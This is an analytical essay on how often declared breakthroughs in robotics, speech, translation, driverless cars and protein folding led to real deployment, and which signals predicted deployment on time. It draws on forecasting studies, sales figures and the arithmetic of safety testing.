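iRobot has put 55 million cleaning robots in homes, according to Brooks. Sales across the industry are now much larger. International Federation of Robotics' *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) reports that the 238 suppliers in its sample sold almost 34.2 million consumer robots in 2025, and in earlier data household chores such as floor cleaning were by far the main use. Suppose that companies sold this many every year and each robot lasted five years. There would then be about 171 million in use, enough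 for roughly 7% of the world's 2.3 billion households. That is large-scale use by number of users, but far from a robot in every home.

Robots that physically help old people have not arrived. Brooks wrote in mid-2026 that nobody had given a solid, repeatable demonstration of a robot helping someone out of bed, washing them or helping them use the toilet. In his view, no laboratory had even produced a robot that could get around almost any American home, with its steps and clutter. He judges other people's demonstrations harshly, but his experience with household robots makes his view worth taking seriously.

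iRobot, which helped create the market for robot vacuums and was their best-known maker, went bankrupt in December 2025 after losing sales to cheaper Chinese competitors. Sales of household robots were growing quickly at the time, so the bankruptcy does not show that the technology failed.

### Shelves that come to the worker

Kiva Systems, founded in 2003, built warehouse robots that moved shelves instead of handling individual products. In a traditional warehouse, workers walk the aisles to collect items. Kiva put the items on movable shelves. A low robot drove under a shelf, lifted it and carried it to a worker, who stayed in one place and picked out the right item by hand.

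The robots navigated by reading markers on the floor and worked in an area closed to people, so they rarely encountered anything unexpected. Customers had to reorganise their warehouses around the robots, which was a big commitment, but it replaced an unsolved robotics problem with a building project that engineers knew how to do. Amazon bought Kiva for $775 million in 2012 and announced in July 2025 that it had deployed its millionth robot, a total that includes several types. In the federation's sample, suppliers sold 117,500 transport and logistics robots to businesses in 2025, 47% of all professional service robots sold.

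Amazon still needed people to pick the items, and in 2015 it held a contest to see whether robots could do it. Each robot had 20 minutes to take twelve listed products from a shelf. The teams knew all 25 possible products in advance but not how they would be arranged. The winning team, from the Technical University of Berlin, picked ten of the twelve, mostly with a suction cup connected to a vacuum cleaner. Suction works on boxes and books, but not on the wire-mesh pencil holder that was also on the list.

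Nikolaus Correll and colleagues estimated that the best robot in the contest could pick about 30 items an hour and failed 16% of the time. A person picks about 400 an hour with very few errors. A warehouse may also stock millions of different products, compared with 25 in the contest, and new ones arrive every day. In May 2025, thirteen years after buying Kiva, Amazon introduced Vulcan, an arm with a sense of touch. The company said Vulcan could handle about three quarters of the types of items in its warehouses and call a person for the rest.

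### Baxter

Rethink Robotics, which Brooks founded in 2008, tried to make a factory arm that didn't need a programmer or a reorganised workplace. It launched Baxter in September 2012 at a price of $22,000. Baxter had two arms and a screen showing a pair of eyes that looked where it was about to reach. To teach it a job, a worker held its wrist and guided it to an object, then to where the object should go. Rethink promised that people with no programming experience could do this, and that factories could avoid most of the usual engineering work.

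Baxter was safe enough to work beside people without a cage, partly because it had springs between its motors and its joints. The robot measured how hard it was pushing by how far a spring stretched, and the arm gave way a little if it hit someone. But the springs also made it slow and imprecise. It could be off by several millimetres and lift only about five pounds. According to Ayres and Miller's figures, arms on sale in 1980 could already return to within 0.3 millimetres of a position. A factory could use Baxter to pack boxes, but not to push a tightly fitting part into place.

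The low price was also less of an advantage than it appeared. A $22,000 robot that works 2,000 hours a year for three years costs $3.67 an hour, while American assembly workers earned about $14 at the time. But a buyer also needs grippers, fixtures to hold the parts, connections to other machines and someone to set everything up. If these cost twice as much as the robot, a common rule of thumb for industrial arms, the total comes to $11 an hour. If the robot also works at half a person's speed, it costs $22 to do what a person does in an hour.

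Rethink tried to remove these extra costs, and it partly succeeded for simple jobs. Some factories used Baxter for packing and for loading machines, and many of the robots went to universities. In 2015 the company added Sawyer, a more precise robot with one arm. Rethink delivered thousands of robots in total, but sales were too low to support the business. It closed in October 2018, when it was short of cash and a planned sale of the company had been cancelled.

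Other companies did better with collaborative robots, which share a workspace with people. Universal Robots, a Danish company whose arms were more like ordinary industrial ones, had sold about 25,000 by the time Rethink closed. In 2022, ten years after Baxter's launch, factories worldwide installed almost 55,000 collaborative robots, 9.9% of all new industrial robots, according to the International Federation of Robotics. But the federation's definition concerns safety, and a robot can meet it without being easy to teach.

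The cost of integration remains a serious obstacle. Müller (2025) writes in *World Robotics 2025* that only a rather small share of companies use robots. Many smaller firms lack the engineers to design the process and set up the cameras, so they depend on specialist integrators, who are "quite often the bottleneck". Rethink had identified a real problem, and the companies that have promoted humanoids since 2023 promise to solve much the same one.

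| Declaration | Deadline | Class in December 2026 | What people got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devol's patent, 1961: a general-purpose machine for repetitive work | June 1971 | Delivered in narrower form | A few hundred arms, for a handful of factory jobs |
| Life, 1970: a machine with average human intelligence | November 1978 | Delivered in narrower form | Language models, decades later, without the manual skills |
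| Gates, 2007: robots almost everywhere in daily life | January 2017 | Delivered in narrower form | Tens of millions of robot vacuum cleaners |
| Rethink, 2012: a factory robot that any worker can teach | September 2022 | Delivered in narrower form, then withdrawn | Thousands of robots, for light work and research |

Only Devol and Life said enough to judge how general the machine should be. The first row is the most debatable. A lenient scorer could call it "on time", because the Unimate was in routine use within the year and the patent did not specify how many factories would buy one. The deadlines for the patent, Gates and Rethink come from the ten-year rule, since none of them named a date for the wider change.

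### What five million industrial robots do

Factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, 11% more than the year before, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). China installed 354,000 of the new robots, or 59%. The number in operation worldwide rose by 9% to five million. The federation expects 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029.

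The federation calculates the five million figure by adding up past installations and assuming that a robot works for about twelve years. Nobody has checked how many of these robots are running. The real number is higher if factories keep their robots for longer, and lower if many stand idle.

Most of the total consists of arms that stay in one place and repeat programmed movements. The federation counts a machine only if it is a "reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator" with at least three axes of movement and works in an industrial setting. The Unimate of 1961 would qualify, but the federation counts Roombas and Kiva robots as service robots because they are not manipulators. "Reprogrammable" means only that someone can change the movements without rebuilding the machine. An arm that learns to handle unfamiliar objects and one that makes the same weld all day each add one to the total,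 so the total could double without robots gaining any new abilities.

The mix of customers also suggests that much of the work is repetitive. According to Müller's figures, electronics companies bought 24% of new robots in 2024, carmakers 23% and metal and machinery companies 16%. Food companies, which have to handle soft and irregular things, bought about 4%.

Industrial robots have reached large-scale use for some tasks but not others. They do most of the welding on car bodies in large modern plants. Manufacturing as a whole had 177 robots for every 10,000 employees in 2024. For robots to do a tenth of the total work done by robots and employees, each would have to do as much as about six people. A welding robot that runs day and night may do that much, but the average robot probably does not.

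Forecasts of robot sales have been far more accurate than forecasts of what robots would be able to do. According to *World survey reports boom in robot investment* (2001), the International Federation of Robotics and the United Nations expected in 2000 that the number of robots in use would grow from 750,000 to nearly 900,000 by 2003. It reached about 800,000. The federation's *World Record* (2016) predicted 2.3 million for 2018, which was slightly too low, and Müller's forecast of 575,000 installations in 2025 was also too low. These forecasters had years of sales figures for a product that customers were already buying, while Life, Gates and Rethink were predicting uses that hardly existed.

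## How often deployment followed, and how late

Seventeen declarations from the five fields now have a verdict. Ten of them included a promise of real-world use. The other seven concerned only a result, such as a test score, a demonstration or the start of a clinical trial, so they have no deployment lag to measure.

The count treats similar statements as one, represented by the earliest. Sergey Brin's 2012 forecast represents all seven about driving, and Bill Gates's 1997 forecast represents three about speech. The count leaves out three declarations that are still open: Waymo's million rides a week, faster drug discovery through AlphaFold, and Isomorphic's clinical trials by the end of 2026. It also leaves out Hinton's forecast about radiologists, because radiology is not one of the five fields.

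In the table, "routine use" includes use for only part of the promised task, and "at least" means the wait had not ended by December 2026.

| Year | Promise or claim | Deadline | Years to routine use | Years to large-scale use | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1954 | Dostert: machine translation in several languages | 1959 | 10 | 52 | Late |
| 1961 | Devol: a general-purpose machine for repetitive work | 1971 | Under 1 | At least 65 | Narrower |
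| 1992 | AT&T: speech recognition for operator calls | 1994 | Under 2 | Under 2 | On time |
| 1997 | Gates: speech as a standard part of the interface | 2007 | Under 1 | 14 | Late |
| 2007 | Gates: robots almost everywhere in daily life | 2017 | 0 | At most 19 | Narrower |
| 2012 | Rethink: a factory robot that any worker can teach | 2022 | At most 6 | At least 14 | Narrower |
| 2012 | Brin and others: self-driving cars for the public | 2017 | 8 | At least 14 | Late |
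| 2012 | Hinton and colleagues: neural networks for speech | None needed | 0 | 0 | On time |
| 2016 | Google: neural translation | None needed | 0 | Under 1 | On time |
| 2020 | DeepMind: a core tool for biologists | 2030 | Under 1 | Under 2, by proteins covered | On time |
| 1970 | Life: a machine with average human intelligence | 1978 | – | – | Narrower |
| 1971 | DARPA: a demonstration of speech understanding | 1976 | – | – | On time |
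| 2016 | Microsoft: parity in conversational speech | None needed | – | – | Narrower |
| 2018 | Microsoft: parity in news translation | None needed | – | – | Narrower |
| 2020 | CASP: structures largely solved for single proteins | None needed | – | – | On time |
| 2020 | Headlines: protein folding solved | None needed | – | – | Narrower |
| 2025 | Hassabis: AI-designed drugs in clinical trials | End of 2025 | – | – | Not yet |

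Six of the 17 (35%) came true on time, three (18%) came true late, seven (41%) came true in narrower form, and one (6%) has not come true. Of the ten that promised use, four came true on time, three late and three in narrower form.

With so few cases, chance could have strongly affected these shares. If the ten were a random sample, the 95% interval for the true share on time would run from 17% to 69%, using Wilson's method, which suits small samples. For all 17, it would run from 17% to 59%. A forecaster can rule out that nearly all declarations come true on time, or nearly none, but can't rule out most shares in between.

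The median wait for some routine use was under a year, but Gates was describing kinds of product that people could already buy, and Google had switched over its translation service before announcing it. The median wait for large-scale use was roughly 12 to 17 years. With ten cases, the median is halfway between the fifth and sixth shortest waits. Unfinished cases can still be ranked, since a wait of at least 65 years belongs near the end however long it finally lasts. The 12-to-17-year range is wide partly because it is unclear when robot vacuum cleaners passed tens of millions of users. The lower figure assumes that this took ten years from 2007.

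### How the rules change the result

The share of successes depends heavily on what counts as one.

| Test | Passed, out of ten | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| People routinely used some version by the deadline | 8 | 49% to 94% |
| The promised use arrived by the deadline | 4 | 17% to 69% |
| The promised use had arrived by December 2026 | 7 | 40% to 89% |

An enthusiast and a sceptic could therefore quote 80% and 40% from the same ten cases without either of them getting a fact wrong.

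Every class stays the same if the threshold for large-scale use is 5% or 25% of a task's volume instead of 10%. Rethink's class comes closest to changing because collaborative robots would pass at 5%, but that category also includes robots that are not easy to teach.

The results depend more on how the forecasts are grouped. If each driving forecast and each of Gates's speech forecasts is counted separately, there are 18 promises of use. Four (22%) came true on time, four came true late, eight came true in narrower form, and two have not come true. If Brooks's list of 18 failed driving forecasts replaces the seven used here, the share on time drops to 4 in 29, or 14%. Four promises came true on time under every count, so the share drops only because more statements about driving and speech are counted. Using the earliest statement to represent each group also makes the record look better.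 If each group were given its most common class instead, driving and speech would both move from late to narrower, and only five of the ten promises would have come true by now.

### Which cases are missing

The intervals assume a random sample, but these ten are well-known cases, some of them famous because they failed. If people are twice as likely to remember a failed declaration as a successful one, four remembered successes and six remembered failures would imply a true success rate of (4 × 2) ÷ (4 × 2 + 6), or 57%. If failures are five times as memorable, the rate is 77%. But the bias could instead favor successes, since failed companies leave few records. If successes are twice as memorable, the true rate is 25%. This uncertainty is at least as large as the sampling uncertainty, and adding more famous cases would not reduce it.

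Several large deployments had no famous declaration before them. Canada's METEO system took over almost half of the weather office's translation, speech recognition handled millions of calls a year from Japanese bank customers, and Kiva's robots spread through Amazon's warehouses. A forecaster who waited for a famous declaration would have missed them. The table omits these cases because they have no promise to score. It also leaves out the years when a field was far from deployment and nobody declared a breakthrough, so it can't show how much a declaration should change a forecast.

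Researchers who collect forecasts about AI have the same problem. In *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, written for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2016) examined a collection of 65 individual forecasts of human-level AI. He found 46 of them came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people who had answered one blogger's questions in 2011 and 2012. He thought people with different contacts might have found quite different forecasts.

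### What studies of old forecasts found

Muehlhauser also read histories of the field and tracked down the original sources of many famous predictions. He concluded that AI hype peaked between 1956 and 1973. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. The next wave of excitement, in the early 1980s, was mostly about expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's decisions on a narrow task. These systems had real customers, and by 1986 one that configured orders at the Digital Equipment Corporation was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year.

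Early researchers were too optimistic, but the often-repeated quotations exaggerate how much. Simon wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do", but in the same passage he expected people to keep an advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment. The best evidence of what the field expected is a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, which Muehlhauser reproduces. Only 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, while 42% thought it would take more than 50. Most of the field was more cautious than its famous members, as the speech researchers of 1997 were more cautious than Gates.

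In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) saw no evidence that expertise improved predictions of human-level AI. They took 95 predictions made since 1950 and reduced each to a single date. Of the 62 by experts, 21 (34%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 by non-experts. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. They also tested and rejected a popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

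The wide disagreement among the experts is good evidence that many of them were wrong. The resemblance to failed predictions is weaker evidence, because it concerns how far ahead people set their dates, not how accurate they were. A 2010 prediction that AI would arrive in 2030 could not have failed by 2012. Armstrong and Sotala also entered a collection of expert opinions as one prediction, the median, so a survey of 67 scientists counts as much as one journalist's prediction. Their data came from the same institute that had assembled Muehlhauser's collection, so the two studies are not independent.

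Studies of technology in general have found different results. In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, Mullins (2018) examined 761 forecasts from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000, all looking at least ten years ahead. Her team could establish the outcome of 435. A forecast counted as successful if the event occurred within 30% of the forecast period on either side of the predicted date, so a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 had to come true between 1997 and 2003. By this test, 47 of 128 technology forecasts (37%) succeeded, compared with the 21% the team calculated for random guesses.

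Even with the same margin, all the late declarations here would still be late. Gates would come closest, with a deadline of October 2010, but speech reached the mainstream a year after that.

Mullins also found that events were as likely to arrive before the forecast date as after it, which seems to contradict the common view that forecasters are too optimistic. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013), an earlier study with some of the same researchers, also found errors equally common in both directions. It found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than those about other technologies.

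But the error in years can be calculated only for events that happened. In Mullins's main sample, that was 236 of 423 forecasts, which leaves out 44%. If someone predicted a Moon colony for 2000, the forecast counts as a failure but is left out of the average error, although it was at least 26 years too early. Forecasts based on expert opinion are affected most, because only 19 of the 58 have an arrival date. Those 19 events arrived on average about six years sooner than the experts had predicted. Nearly all the expert forecasts came from one 1964 RAND Corporation report, which predicted some things that already existed, including a light rocket weapon for soldiers much like the bazooka of 1942. The finding that forecasters err equally in both directions therefore applies only to technologies that arrive, and forecasters rarely know in advance which those will be.

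The most favourable result comes from the US Army Research Laboratory. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) collected 81 statements about the technology of 2020 from five sources published between 1991 and 2000, including a novel. Ten senior Army scientists scored each statement from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), and the average score was 0.76. Forecasts about information, such as sensors and electronic warfare, averaged 0.87, compared with 0.65 for physical things such as weapons and vehicles.

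Kott and Perconti's score of 0.76 is far higher than 37%, but they set a much easier test. They counted a technology if any advanced country had built and qualified a working system, put it on sale or tried it in the field by 2020. They chose this test because armies often wait for a war before buying equipment in quantity. At least nine of the ten promises of use in the table would have passed it by their deadlines, including the promise of driverless cars, which Waymo was testing in 2017. The Army study is good evidence that people can foresee which machines engineers will manage to build, but little evidence that they can foresee when many people will use them. Kott and Perconti also didn't count important technologies that nobody had forecast, which they acknowledge is a serious limitation.

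Two older studies fall between these results. Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, examined 100 forecasts that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener made in 1967. Fewer than half had come true by 2000, but about 80% of those on computers and communication had. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, found that fewer than half of American predictions from that period had come true or were on the way. People were significantly worse at predicting the effects of a technology than the technology itself, and specialists in a subject did no better than anyone else.

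Muehlhauser later looked for more studies of this kind and found a few, which share many of the same limitations, according to a 2019 review published by Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Their success rates differ so much partly because each team chose its own definition of success. None of the studies scored declarations specifically, and declarations are more likely to be too early, because a product announced as imminent can hardly arrive sooner than predicted. Some forecasts are too pessimistic, such as speech researchers' expectation in 2009 that hidden Markov models would last until 2033, but people don't announce forecasts like that as breakthroughs.

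In 1995, the textbook writers Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig correctly predicted that a chess program would overtake Garry Kasparov in 1997. They plotted the ratings of the best programs since 1965 and extended the line. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) describes this as an exception to a generally poor record and suggests that it worked because chess ratings are a specific, widely accepted measure. Russell and Norvig were also predicting only two years ahead, from a trend that Simon did not have in 1957.

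### Whether the waits are getting shorter

One of the four promises of use made before 2000 came true on time, compared with three of the six made since. This slightly suggests improvement, but reclassifying a single case would remove most of the difference. The lags are a worse guide because recent declarations are not old enough to have long ones. Large-scale use came 52 years after Dostert's declaration, and no declaration made after 1974 is that old yet.

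Chatbots are much stronger evidence. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 as a research preview, with no promise of a mass product, and reported 800 million weekly users in October 2025. About 55% of American adults under 65 used generative AI in August 2025, according to a survey by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming. By comparison, about 20% had used a computer three years after the first IBM personal computer, and about 30% had used the internet at a similar stage. Coding agents, which write and test software with little supervision, spread even faster among programmers. Anthropic said that Claude Code had reached $1 billion in annualized revenue by November 2025, six months after its general release.

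These products were easy to deploy because people already owned the phones and computers, and a programmer can install an agent in minutes and run tests to see whether its code works. The length of the wait also depends on the starting date. Chatbots took about a year counted from the first public release, which is closer to how the table above treats other products. Brooks counts from the neural networks of the 1950s in his table of time scales, which makes the wait over sixty years, but that is the wrong comparison for a declaration because nobody in 1958 could have bought a chatbot.

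Kapoor and colleagues accept that AI will keep improving quickly, but expect its effects to depend on how fast people and organisations change. They criticise both people who think a superintelligent AI would simply overcome such obstacles and people who treat existing organisations as fixed. They argue that finding a bottleneck should be the start of an analysis, because institutions can sometimes remove it. If they are right, a historical lag of 15 years need not apply to future deployments.

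They report a growing gap between what AI can do on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. In their first tests, expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers by leading AI agents. This supports their view that coding is a poor guide to other work, although such results go out of date quickly. They published the argument while launching an organisation to study bottlenecks, so they have some interest in bottlenecks being important.

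Figures for companies fit their view better than figures for individuals. The US Census Bureau found that just under 10% of American firms were using AI to produce goods or services in August 2025, up from about 4% two years earlier. Bick and his colleagues estimated that workers spent 5.7% of all work hours using generative AI that month.

Individuals clearly take up software faster than they used to. It is harder to tell whether organisations are also changing faster, but the share of work hours spent using AI gives a way to check. That share rose from 4.1% to 5.7% in the nine months to August 2025. If it kept growing by the same amount each month, it would reach 10% in about August 2027, less than five years after ChatGPT's release. That would be far quicker than the median of 18 years that Gross and colleagues found for earlier technologies, though their threshold was stricter. However,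 the share measures time spent using AI rather than work that AI has taken over, and a company can reach 10% without changing how it operates.

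## Which signs told real turning points from premature ones

Only four of the ten promises of practical use came true on time, so a forecaster who called all ten premature would have been right six times. A signal is useful only if it predicts more than six of the ten outcomes correctly. The table shows which of six candidate signals were present on the day each promise was made.

| Promise | On time? | Blind test | Test like the job | Cheap errors | Existing devices | Already in use | Narrow task |
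|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dostert, 1954 | No | No | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Devol, 1961 | No | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| AT&T, 1992 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Gates on speech, 1997 | No | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gates on robots, 2007 | No | No | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Rethink, 2012 | No | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Brin and others, 2012 | No | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
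| Speech networks, 2012 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google translation, 2016 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| AlphaFold, 2020 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| **Outcomes matched** | | 6 | 10 | 9 | 9 | 6 | 9 |

A signal matches an outcome if it was present for a promise that came true on time, or absent for a premature one. Each entry is a judgement made after the outcome was known, and several could be judged the other way.

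The ten cases are too alike to show whether two other signs were useful. The first is whether the speaker had no stake in the claim, and every speaker here had a product to sell or a project to fund. The second is whether the developers had published how much human help their system needed, which hardly any had done.

### Blind tests

Predicting deployment from blind tests would have been no more accurate than calling every promise premature. A forecaster can check whether a test was blind by asking who chose the cases, who scored them and whether the developers could have seen them first. Two of the ten promises were backed by a blind test. AlphaFold's came true on time, but Brin's, which followed DARPA's 2007 race, came true late. AT&T, Google and the speech researchers of 2012 relied mainly on tests they ran themselves, but their systems were in large-scale use within two years.

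Blind tests are much better than a company's own tests at showing whether a result is real, though a real result can still need a lot of work before it becomes a product. CASP's finding about single proteins held up, while Microsoft's two parity claims, which it had tested itself, weakened when outsiders repeated the work.

Harpy, a 1976 speech system, is the hardest case. It beat targets set five years earlier, yet comparable dictation software took another 21 years to reach ordinary users. The targets did not cover demand, and nobody's work required requesting documents in a fixed grammar at $5 a sentence. A forecaster in 1976 could have found this out by asking who would pay for the system as it stood.

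The 2007 race had independent judges, but it tested something much easier than driving in a city, and the public had to wait thirteen years for driverless rides.

### Whether the test resembles the job

Observers can check for this signal by listing what users will give the system and looking for anything the test left out. AT&T tested its five commands on real callers, with background noise. The speech networks of 2012 improved Google's own voice input. Dostert's machine, by contrast, translated only sentences that its makers had fitted to its dictionary.

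This signal matches all ten outcomes, which is suspiciously good. Brin's promise is marked "no" in the table because Google's cars almost always had trained operators behind the wheel, and the promised service would not. But the cars were already driving on public roads, and a scorer in 2012 might well have chosen "yes". Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* puts their total at about 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015. Rethink's entry could also change if a packing table counts as typical factory work. With both changes, the signal would match eight outcomes.

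Good evidence from outside the ten cases supports this sign, since Epic's sepsis program and some radiology models did worse in new hospitals.

Canada's attempt to translate aircraft manuals is the clearest counterexample. The system did well on real manuals in its public demonstration, but the project ended because extending the dictionary cost too much. A realistic test can show that a system does the tested work well without showing how much the next batch of work will cost.

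### What a mistake costs

A forecaster can ask what happens to a user when the system is wrong, and how the user would find out. If the user would just try again, developers can release early and improve the system while people use it. If somebody might die, developers first need evidence that deaths will be very rare, and that evidence is slow to collect.

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, two researchers at the RAND Corporation, calculated how slow. Let *F* be the chance of a death in any one mile. The chance of driving *n* miles without a death is then (1 − *F*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that a fleet's death rate is no higher than *F*, its owner needs so many death-free miles that a fleet with rate *F* would manage them only 5% of the time:

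(1 − *F*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *F*) ≈ 3 / *F*

Since ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3 and, for a tiny *F*, ln(1 − *F*) is almost exactly −*F*, *n* is about 3 ÷ *F*. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so *F* is 0.0000000109 and *n* is about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to drive that far.

That is the easiest version of the test, because it assumes no fatal accidents. If the fleet has one, the same method requires about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculate that showing a fleet is 20% safer than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists, would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the hundred cars. Testing for more common events takes far less driving. Showing that the rate of reported injuries is no higher than that of human drivers takes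 3.9 million injury-free miles, or two months.

The death rate from human driving has barely changed since. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) gives 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles for 2025, which lowers the required distance to about 272 million miles.

The same arithmetic sets an easy test for a translation service. To show that no more than one sentence in a hundred comes out badly wrong, its developer needs 300 good sentences in a row (3 ÷ 0.01). At Google's 2016 volume of Chinese-to-English translation, 300 requests arrived about every second and a half. The developer doesn't need this proof before release, because a reader who gets nonsense can ignore it.

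By the same rule, even 360 flawless miles in the 2007 race would have shown, with 95% confidence, only that the cars averaged fewer than one mistake every 120 miles.

Waymo probably passed the 275-million-mile threshold only in early July 2026. The company says its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver by the end of June, and earlier in the year it reported driving over 4 million miles a week. It also reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had in the same areas, or roughly 3 crashes instead of 58.

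These figures do not complete the test for deaths, because Waymo's main comparison combines deaths with serious injuries. The comparison also covers only surface streets in five metropolitan areas without much snow, and Quartz (2026) reports that analysts object that the cars use only roads the company has mapped in advance. However, the 275 million miles may be too strict a requirement. A fleet's record includes every fatal crash involving one of its cars, whoever caused it, while the national rate counts each death once across the miles driven by all vehicles. Waymo notes that the 5.9 million crashes American police recorded in 2022 involved 10.5 million vehicles, so a fair comparison rate for one fleet would be higher than 1.09.

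An independent study has now confirmed part of the result. It covered roughly 50 million miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

All this evidence came years after Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in October 2020. Deployment is slower where errors can do serious harm, but companies and regulators don't wait for statistical proof. Kalra and Paddock expected this and recommended pilot studies in which developers, insurers, government and consumers would share the liability.

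A safety researcher on the mailing-list thread *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* makes a related objection, that their method considers only the miles a car has driven and ignores the precautions any builder would take, which justify some confidence beforehand. Suppose engineers think a car is either half as deadly as a human driver or three times as deadly. Fifty million miles without a death are about 3.9 times as likely if the car is the safer kind. Engineers who were 50% confident that it was safer would then be 80% confident, and those who started at 90% would reach 97%. The objection is sound, but the result then depends on the starting figure, which outsiders can rarely check.

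Whether a system's errors would do little harm matches the outcome in nine of the ten cases. The exception is Dostert's forecast. American scientists could have thrown away a bad translation from Russian in 1954, but the machine produced no useful translations. A mediocre system can come into use when its errors do little harm, but it still has to be right often enough to be worth consulting.

Biologists, who could tolerate a wrong protein shape, used AlphaFold's predictions within months, while medicines based on the same predictions still need years of trials. This is a better comparison than any between two rows of the table, because the method and the date are the same in both cases.

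Users also have to notice an error before they can discard it, which is hard when a system makes up text, as Whisper sometimes does. As systems become more fluent, it gets harder to judge from a demonstration whether users will notice errors, because the person watching is likely to miss the same mistakes as the user.

### Existing devices and returning customers

A forecaster can judge how a product will reach people by listing everything a new user would have to buy, install, rebuild or learn. The list was empty for Google's neural translation but long for the Unimate, an industrial robot.

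This signal also matches nine outcomes, and research on how innovations spread supports it. In *Diffusion of Innovations*, the 1962 book that shaped that field, the sociologist Everett Rogers argued that people adopt a new product faster if it fits what they already have and do, and if they can try it at little cost. The rapid spread of chatbots after 2022 fits his account well.

Gates's 1997 forecast about speech is the exception in the table. People already had computers on their desks, but they also had keyboards, and most found typing quicker. Robot vacuum cleaners are a counterexample in the other direction. They are new machines that companies have to manufacture and sell, yet tens of millions of households bought one, so the lack of an existing device delays deployment but doesn't prevent it.

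Repeated use matches only six outcomes, although it ought to be the best signal. People were already dictating to computers in 1997 and vacuuming with Roombas in 2007, but Gates was promising much more than that. AT&T and DeepMind had hardly any outside users when they announced their results, yet they deployed quickly. If we count only use for the whole promised task, both of Gates's entries become "no" and the signal matches eight outcomes. That version is almost circular, though, because a system that people already use for the promised task has been deployed.

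Operating records, such as the monthly ride counts from California's regulator that Hubbard reports, are the best way to observe continued use. A count of people who have tried a product is much weaker evidence. When Waymo opened its Houston service to everyone in August 2026, it said it had welcomed more than 100,000 riders from its interest list since February. That figure shows a lot of curiosity, but not how many riders came back. Even returning, paying customers don't guarantee that a service will last, as Cruise's closure showed.

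### Human backup per unit of work

A system that needs less human help each year for the same amount of work is getting cheaper and more reliable. To see this, a forecaster has to compare the rate of human intervention on at least two dates, under similar conditions.

In 2018, before the carmakers' deadlines, Andrew Moore, then dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon, calculated that for self-driving cars to reach 99.9999% safety and launch in the early 2020s, safety drivers' interventions would have to fall by more than 60% every year. He believed progress was much slower. *Another AI winter could usher in a dark period for artificial intelligence*, the Popular Science article that quotes him, reports that interventions fell by about 20% in some years and by less than 10% in others.

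If interventions fall 60% a year, they reach a hundredth of their starting level in five years (0.4⁵ ≈ 0.01). At 20% a year, this takes about 21 years, and at 5%, about 90.

Two engineers' rules of thumb can be compared as yearly reductions in failures. Brooks said in his 2025 talk that a robot technology needs ten or more years after a laboratory demonstration to work 99.9% of the time, and another ten years for each further nine. A tenfold reduction in failures every ten years is about 21% a year, very close to the better years that Popular Science described. Karpathy's two or three nines in five years at Tesla come to a reduction of between 60% and 75% a year. Brooks's estimate of the time each nine takes is four to six times as long as Karpathy's, so neither rule is safe to use without data from the system being assessed.

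Brooks's rule also depends heavily on which demonstration you count from. In his talk, he lists four waves of self-driving cars, beginning in 1987, 1997, 2007 and about 2010. Counting 40 years to reach six nines gives 2027 from the first wave and 2047 from the third.

Andrew Moore was right about the carmakers, since neither General Motors nor Ford met its target date. But Waymo opened its driverless taxi service two years later, so a forecaster who had concluded that such taxis were decades away would have been badly wrong. Waymo started in easy suburbs with remote helpers available, and had not solved driving in general. A developer can reduce interventions just by choosing easier streets, so a drop between two dates is a sign of progress only if the conditions stayed the same.

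None of the ten promises came with such a series of figures, so this signal has no score. It does have a clear mechanism behind it, because someone has to be paid for every intervention.

### Narrow tasks and interested speakers

The wording of a declaration usually shows how narrow the task is. AT&T promised to recognise a handful of commands, and the speech researchers of 2012 had replaced one component of an existing system, but Devol's patent application gave his goal as "Universal Automation". Narrowness matches the outcome in nine cases. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues also found narrow systems far ahead of general ones when they assessed technology readiness.

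Google's translation service is the exception, since users could type in anything. It succeeded because they would accept a rough translation on almost any subject. The task was broad, but the fact that errors did little harm seems to have made up for that.

Harpy shows the opposite failure, because its task was extremely narrow but researchers had chosen it to test the technology. AT&T's five commands were equally restrictive, but operators were already being paid to respond to them on an enormous number of calls. A narrow task is a good sign mainly when someone already pays to have it done.

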